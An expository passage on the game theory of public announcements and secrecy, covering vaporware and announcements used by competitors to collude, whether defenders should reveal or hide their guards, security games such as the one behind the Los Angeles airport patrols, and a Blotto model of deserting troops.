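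An incumbent that cares about later launches may restrain its announcements to protect its reputation. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in *Vaporware*, found that when a firm's reputation matters, its early announcements can convey part of what it knows about its product's quality, even though they are cheap talk.

Software firms have often missed the release dates they announced. Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao reported in 2001 that 47% of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995 arrived more than three months late. Lateness alone is poor evidence that these firms were trying to hold off rivals, though some may have been. In a 1995 survey by the Standish Group, a research firm, 84% of 8,000 American software projects failed to finish on time, on budget and with every planned feature, and most of the teams behind them had no rival to deceive.

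Missing an announced date can also be expensive. Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal studied 101 firms that admitted in 1997 or earlier that a product would be late, and found that their market value fell by an average of 5.25%, or about $119 million. A firm that expects to be late has a reason not to name a date, unless keeping a rival out is worth more than the loss in market value.

### When the audience is a rival

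Competitors may use public announcements to tell each other their plans and so compete less. Competition authorities usually accept announcements that customers or investors need, such as news of an airline route that people can book, but become concerned when the information is useful mainly to rivals. The European Commission's 2011 guidelines on cooperation between competitors list capacity and investment, as well as prices, among the information that can help firms collude. According to the guidelines, a genuinely public announcement by one firm is generally not collusion, but there may be collusion when rivals repeatedly adjust their announcements in response to each other's.

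The US Department of Justice made such an accusation against eight airlines in 1992. It said they had used a shared fare database to propose increases that would start on a future date, watched how the other airlines responded, and then changed or withdrew the proposals until they agreed. The airlines settled, and the resulting court orders restricted such announcements.

In 2004 the head of Valassis, one of only two American publishers of a type of newspaper advertising insert, told stock analysts on a call that the company would stop using low prices to win its rival's customers. But it would return to a price war if the rival kept pursuing Valassis's customers. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, which it can challenge even if the rival never accepts. In 2006 Valassis agreed to an order forbidding it to make such invitations.

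The main issue in the European Commission's case against 14 container shipping lines was whether their price announcements bound them. The lines regularly published the size of their next price increase several weeks ahead, but they didn't give the full price and weren't obliged to apply the increase. The figures were of little use to customers, but each line could use them to find out whether the others would raise prices too. In 2016 the companies promised that any future announcement would include the main parts of the total price, appear no more than 31 days before the price took effect, and bind them to a maximum price, though they could still offer customers a lower one.

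## Showing or hiding defences from an attacker

A defender with several targets to protect, such as a police force, can post its guards in plain view or hide their positions from an attacker who will choose one target. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that terrorists study defences and plan around them. This may be a reason for secrecy, but it also means that a defender can influence which target an attacker chooses by showing its defences.

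### Steering the attacker

Suppose a defender has to protect a power station and a statue. If an attack on the station succeeds, the defender loses 100 and the attacker gains 60. If an attack on the statue succeeds, the defender loses 20 and the attacker gains 40. An attack on an unguarded target always succeeds, and x units of guards reduce the chance of success to 1/(1 + x). The defender has one unit of guards, which it can divide between the two targets in any proportion.

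With no guards, the attacker chooses the station and the defender loses 100. If the defender openly posts 0.8 units at the station and 0.2 at the statue, each target is worth 33.3 to the attacker. A tiny shift of guards towards the station makes the statue the attacker's better choice, and the defender's expected loss falls to 16.7. An attacker with other plans worth more than 33.3 would not attack.

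If the attacker can't see the guards, the defender still posts them the same way in equilibrium, but the attacker now chooses the station 31% of the time. If it always chose the statue, the defender would move guards there, and the station would become the better target. The defender's expected loss is 28.7, more than 70% higher than when the attacker can see the guards.

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) found that the defender prefers to make its allocation public even when it doesn't know how much the attacker values each target. As in von Stengel and Zamir's theorem, the defender can always publish the allocation it would have used in secret. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) proved a similar result for cases where the attacker has a single best response to the secret allocation. It concludes that defenders should generally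 advertise their defences.

Uncertainty about the attacker can remove the advantage of publishing the allocation, though. Suppose half of all attackers value the statue at only 20. With one unit of guards, the defender can't divert these attackers from the station. The defender does best to put every guard at the station, for an expected loss of 35. Publishing this allocation makes no difference, because attackers would have guessed it.

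Steering also means that a target can be too secure, as Bier (2005) explains in an earlier report with the same title. Suppose the statue stands in a fortress where only 10% of attacks succeed, and all the guards are at the station. The attacker chooses the station, where half of attacks succeed, and the defender expects to lose 50. If the defender weakened the fortress until just over 75% of attacks on the statue would succeed, the attacker would choose the statue instead, and the expected loss would fall to about 15.

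Diverting an attacker by showing defences helps only if the defender would mind losing the alternative target much less. Bier imagines a costly technology that makes buildings of more than 100 storeys invulnerable. If attackers move on to buildings of 99 storeys, the country is hardly any safer. If the other building belongs to someone else, the diversion puts its owner at greater risk.

### Deterring the attacker altogether

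Zhuang and Bier also let the attacker choose how much effort to make. In one of their examples, the chance of damage is

a / (10(a + d + 1)),

where a is the attacker's effort and d is the defender's spending. Suppose success is worth 25 to the attacker and costs the defender 500. Their formulas give these results:

| Defences | Defender's spending | Attacker's effort | Defender's total expected cost |
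|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 1.27 | 0.11 | 3.65 |
| Visible | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Hidden spending can't deter this attacker completely. If it did, the defender would have no reason to keep spending, and the attacker would then have a reason to attack. Visible spending avoids this problem because the defender commits the money before the attacker decides whether to attack.

Visible defences can also make a determined attacker try harder. In Zhuang and Bier's model, an attacker who values success at 500 raises its effort from 6.1 to 12.5 as the defender's spending rises from 0 to 11.5. The chance of damage falls from 8.6% to 5%, but it would have fallen to 3.3% if the attacker's effort had stayed the same. The defender would have to spend 49 to deter this attacker completely, which isn't worthwhile if it stands to lose 500 from an attack. Its best choice is to spend 11.5, whether or not the attacker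 can see the defences. Zhuang and Bier intend the model to give general lessons and warn that its quantities would be hard to estimate for a real target.

### When protection reveals a weakness

All these attackers already know how vulnerable each target is. An attacker who doesn't know may be able to infer it from where the defender places guards. The political scientist Robert Powell studied this problem in a 2007 article about a defender with private information about its own weaknesses.

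Suppose an airport has two terminals and loses 100 if an attack on either succeeds. Attacks on the old terminal succeed 30% of the time. The new terminal may have a security flaw, and only the airport knows whether it does. Attacks there succeed 50% of the time if the flaw exists and 5% if it doesn't, and the attacker thinks both cases are equally likely. The airport has a spare team of guards that would cut the new terminal's figures to 40% and 4%.

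If the airport never uses the team, the attacker expects a 27.5% chance of success at the new terminal, so it attacks the old one and the airport loses 30 on average. If the airport sends the team only when there is a flaw, an attacker who knows this can infer the flaw from seeing the guards. It then attacks the new terminal and succeeds 40% of the time. The airport's average loss, counting the cases with and without a flaw, rises to 35, even though the extra guards cost nothing and make the terminal harder to attack.

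The airport can avoid revealing whether the new terminal has a flaw by treating it the same way in either case. If the team is always there, the attacker learns nothing and goes to the old terminal. Powell found that a defender should ignore its private information in this way when allocating resources if secrecy matters more to it than fixing the weakness. But if the attacker thinks a flaw is 80% likely, it will attack an unreinforced new terminal anyway, and the airport loses 41 on average. Sending the team only when there is a flaw then reduces the loss to 38, even though it reveals whether the flaw exists.

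A defender can use the same inference to mislead an attacker. An airport with a sound new terminal would like an attacker to see extra guards, suspect a flaw and attack the terminal, where the attack will probably fail. Bier gives a similar example from computer security, where defenders set up honeypots, which are worthless machines that seem to hold valuable data. Bier also notes that some attackers, such as hackers who want to show off, may prefer a well-defended target, so advertising the target's defences would attract them.

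Jun Zhuang, Vicki Bier and Oguzhan Alagoz extended this kind of model in 2010 to a contest over several periods. In each period, the defender can tell the truth, say nothing or lie about its defences, and the attacker also learns from the results of earlier attacks. They found cases in which secrecy or deception makes security cheaper for the defender, sometimes for more than one period.

### Publishing the odds but not the patrol

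Secrecy also matters when a defender can't divide its guards finely. Suppose the defender of the power station and the statue has a single dog team that stops any attack on the target it guards. An attacker who knows where the team is today will attack the other target.

The defender can instead publish the odds and hide each day's choice. If the team is at the station 60% of the time, each target is worth 24 to the attacker. With slightly higher odds for the station, the attacker chooses the statue, which is unguarded about 60% of the time. Here are the defender's expected losses:

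| What the attacker knows | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|
| Neither the published odds nor today's post | 16.7 |
| The odds, just over 60% for the station | 12 |
| Today's post, drawn from those odds | 52 |
| The team is always at the station | 20 |

Computer scientists call models like this security games. The attacker chooses a target, and guarding that target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The two sides may value the targets differently, so the game needn't be zero-sum. Security planners in Los Angeles and in the American air marshal service have used such models to schedule guards, assuming that attackers who watch for long enough can learn how likely each target is to be guarded.

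### When the defender need not know whether it is watched

The assumption that the attacker can see the defender's odds may be wrong, since some attackers strike without studying the guards, and undercover officers are hard to observe. In the example with the dog team, this barely affects the defender's choice. The defender posts the team at the station 60% of the time if the attacker can't see the odds, and slightly more often if the attacker can.

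Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, proved that a defender's best public commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy if the attacker hits only one target and any team that can guard a group of targets can also guard any smaller selection of them.

For the proof, suppose a commitment left the attacker with more than the lowest payoff the defender could hold it to. The defender could then guard all of the attacker's favourite targets a little more, in amounts that keep them the favourites. The attacker would still choose among the same targets, but each would be better protected, so the original commitment can't have been the best. The best commitment therefore holds the attacker to that lowest payoff. In a security game, the strategies that do this are exactly the defender's Nash strategies.

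A defender in such a game can use the same odds however likely it is that someone is watching. It also can't choose the wrong equilibrium strategy, because each one is a best response to every equilibrium strategy of the attacker. But being watched can affect how much it loses, as the difference between 12 and 16.7 shows.

Air marshals don't meet the second condition, because a marshal who flies out also has to fly back. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, one marshal can cover either of two pairs of flights. The attacker is interested only in the first pair, and the payoffs for those two flights are:

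| | Marshal on board | No marshal |
|---|---|---|
| First flight: defender, attacker | 10, 2 | 9, 5 |
| Second flight: defender, attacker | −2, 3 | −3, 4 |

The defender much prefers an attack on the first flight. If it publicly covers this pair half the time, both flights are worth 3.5 to the attacker. The attacker then chooses the first (assuming it breaks the tie in the defender's favour), and the defender gets 9.5. If the attacker can't see the odds, the defender will cover the pair every time, because a marshal always helps on a flight under attack. The attacker expects this and chooses the second flight, where it gets 3 rather than the 2 it would get from the first, and the defender gets −2.

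Cases where the best commitment is not a Nash strategy seem to be rare. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. When there was one attack and each marshal had to cover two or three targets together, fewer than 6% of games were such cases. When there were many possible tours to choose from, none were.

They were much more common when the attacker could strike several targets at once. In one example, an attacker strikes two of three targets, and the defender has one guard. If the first target is attacked, the defender loses 10 if it is guarded and 11 if not. If either of the others is attacked, the defender loses nothing if it is guarded and 3 if not. When the attacker knows the odds that each target is guarded, the defender guards the first target two thirds of the time to keep the attacker away from it, and expects to lose 5. When the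 odds are hidden, guarding the first target can't influence the attacker and reduces the loss from an attack there by only 1. The defender therefore leaves it open, the attacker always strikes it, and the expected loss rises to 12.5.

### The Los Angeles airport system

At Los Angeles International Airport, the ARMOR program uses a security game to plan where police put checkpoints on the roads to the terminals and which terminals the dog teams patrol. The teams are interchangeable and each covers one place at a time, so the model meets the condition on groups of targets. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that, under a further mild condition on the payoffs, there is only one best set of odds. The police can use those odds without finding out whether anyone is watching, provided they face a single attack.

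Korzhyk and colleagues cite a terrorist manual that shows planners collecting much of their information from public sources, which is some reason to think attackers do watch. It is much harder to tell whether the random patrols have prevented any attacks. Attacks on any one airport are so rare that years without one could easily be luck, and an attacker who gives up after watching the terminals leaves no record. The mathematics also can't show that the police have correctly judged what an attacker wants.

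### Attackers who make mistakes

Security games usually assume that an attacker who watches the defences will choose the best target, even if it is only slightly better than the others. The dog team's published odds, like the tax office's best audit rate, leave almost no room for mistakes. The defender loses 12 on average if the attacker chooses the statue, but 40 if the attacker chooses the station.

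One common way to model mistakes is quantal response, in which the attacker chooses better targets more often but not always. Suppose that for every 10 units by which one target is worth more to the attacker than the other, the odds of choosing it rise by a factor of about 2.7. The defender's expected losses are then:

| Time the team spends at the station | Attacker never makes mistakes | Attacker makes mistakes |
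|---|---|---|
| Just over 60% | 12 | 26 |
| 61% | 12.2 | 24.9 |
| 80% | 16 | 16.5 |

An increase from 60% to 61% is enough to steer a perfect attacker but hardly affects an attacker who makes mistakes. At 80%, the defender gives up 4 against the perfect attacker but saves nearly 10 against the mistake-prone one.

In *Beyond Best Response* (2026), Rahman, Sayed and colleagues tested this kind of insurance on simulated computer networks with real software vulnerabilities. The defender publishes the odds of placing a decoy on each device, and the attacker then picks a device. In the main network of 16 devices, the best plan against a perfect attacker leaves five devices equally attractive to the attacker. The plan's expected score is −76.92 only if the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour. Attackers who chose among the five at random lowered the score to about −77.4.

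A plan designed for attackers who make mistakes did better in all 144 comparisons, which covered four versions of the game and many wrong guesses about how error-prone the attacker was. The gain in the main network was small, between 0.03 and 0.49 points, or less than 1% of the score. The gains of 46% to 175% that Rahman and colleagues emphasise come from separate games with other payoffs. But a defender who relies on a favourable tie can lose much more. When the researchers scored the same vulnerabilities by an older system, the plan for a perfect attacker did about 17 points worse than expected.

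The hedged plan also did well against most attackers whose mistakes followed a different pattern. It lost slightly, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, to attackers who usually or always chose one best target, because its caution was unnecessary against them.

An attacker that makes some mistakes can be more dangerous than either a perfect one or a random one. A perfect attacker is easier to steer, and a random one often wastes its attack. In the dog-team example, the defender can hold its loss to 12 against a perfect attacker and about 16.5 against the one that makes some mistakes. Against an attacker that chooses at random, the defender can leave the team at the station and lose only 10. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern in a network of eight devices.

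All these attackers were computer programs, but Korzhyk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people chose targets after seeing only a few samples of the guards' behaviour. A plan that allowed for a known bias in how people estimate probabilities did better than the alternatives, which suggests that a defender should study how real attackers misjudge what they see.

### Troops who may desert

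An attacking general may be willing to take a risk that the troops are not. *Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence* (Mott, Grimsman and Paarporn, 2026) studies a Blotto game with two battlefields, in which attacking troops desert if they think their chance of capture is above some limit. Each defending soldier can capture one attacker, and the attacking side wins a battlefield if at least one of its soldiers gets through. The defender scores 1 for holding both battlefields, 0 for holding one and −1 for losing both.

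Suppose each side has two soldiers, and each general is equally likely to send both left, both right or one each way. On one occasion, the attackers split up and both defenders go left. The danger the attackers see depends on what they know:

| What the attacking soldiers know | Chance of capture they expect |
|---|---|
| Only the generals' odds | 5/9 for both |
| Where both sides' forces are, but not their own posting | 1/2 for both |
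| Their own posting too | 1 on the left, 0 on the right |

If the soldiers' limit is 0.52, they desert when they know only the odds, and the defender holds both battlefields. If they know how the forces are divided but not where they will go, both attack, and the one on the right gets through. If they know their own postings, the one on the left deserts, but the one on the right still gets through.

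Whether the defender wants the soldiers to know their own postings depends on a simple comparison. Mott and colleagues proved that this knowledge can only hurt the defender if the soldiers' limit is below the number of defenders divided by the number of attackers. Otherwise, it can only help. Their equations give the following equilibrium scores for four attackers against two defenders, where the ratio is one half:

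| Soldiers' limit | Defender's score if they don't know their postings | Defender's score if they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.33 | 0 |

The ratio is the largest share of the attackers that the defenders could capture. Soldiers with a risk limit of 0.4 won't accept that much danger, so the defender can often make the whole force desert. But if the soldiers know where they are posted, the attacking general can send one to one battlefield and three to the other. Wherever the defenders go, one of these groups will accept its own risk and get through. Soldiers with a limit of 0.6 will attack unless they know their postings, in which case some desert because they learn that their own battlefield is especially dangerous.

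When soldiers know only the odds, the game may have no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. Mott and colleagues proved this for two soldiers on each side when the limit is at least 1/2 but below 2/3. For example, if the limit is 0.6 and the attacking general splits the pair a third of the time, the defender can make the average chance of capture 2/3 by always splitting its own pair, and everyone deserts. To prevent this, the attacking general can split the pair at most a fifth of the time. The defender then does better to keep its own pair together and guess which side the attackers will choose. The attacking general can then gain by always splitting the pair, since one soldier is sure to get through. But if the defender also switches to always splitting, capture is certain and everyone deserts, so the attacking general has to change plans again.

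An ordinary zero-sum game with a finite number of choices always has an equilibrium, because the payoff of a mixed strategy is the average of the payoffs of its separate actions. In this game, a small change in the odds of capture can make the whole attacking force desert at once, so the payoff jumps. If the soldiers' limit on the risk of capture is 0.6, the defender can guarantee itself a score of only 1/3, while the attacking general cannot hold it below 0.4, so there is no single value to use as the baseline for judging an announcement. If the limit is below 1/2, however, the defender can safely announce that it will put one soldier on each battlefield. Nobody then attacks, because every possible attack carries at least a 50% chance of capture.
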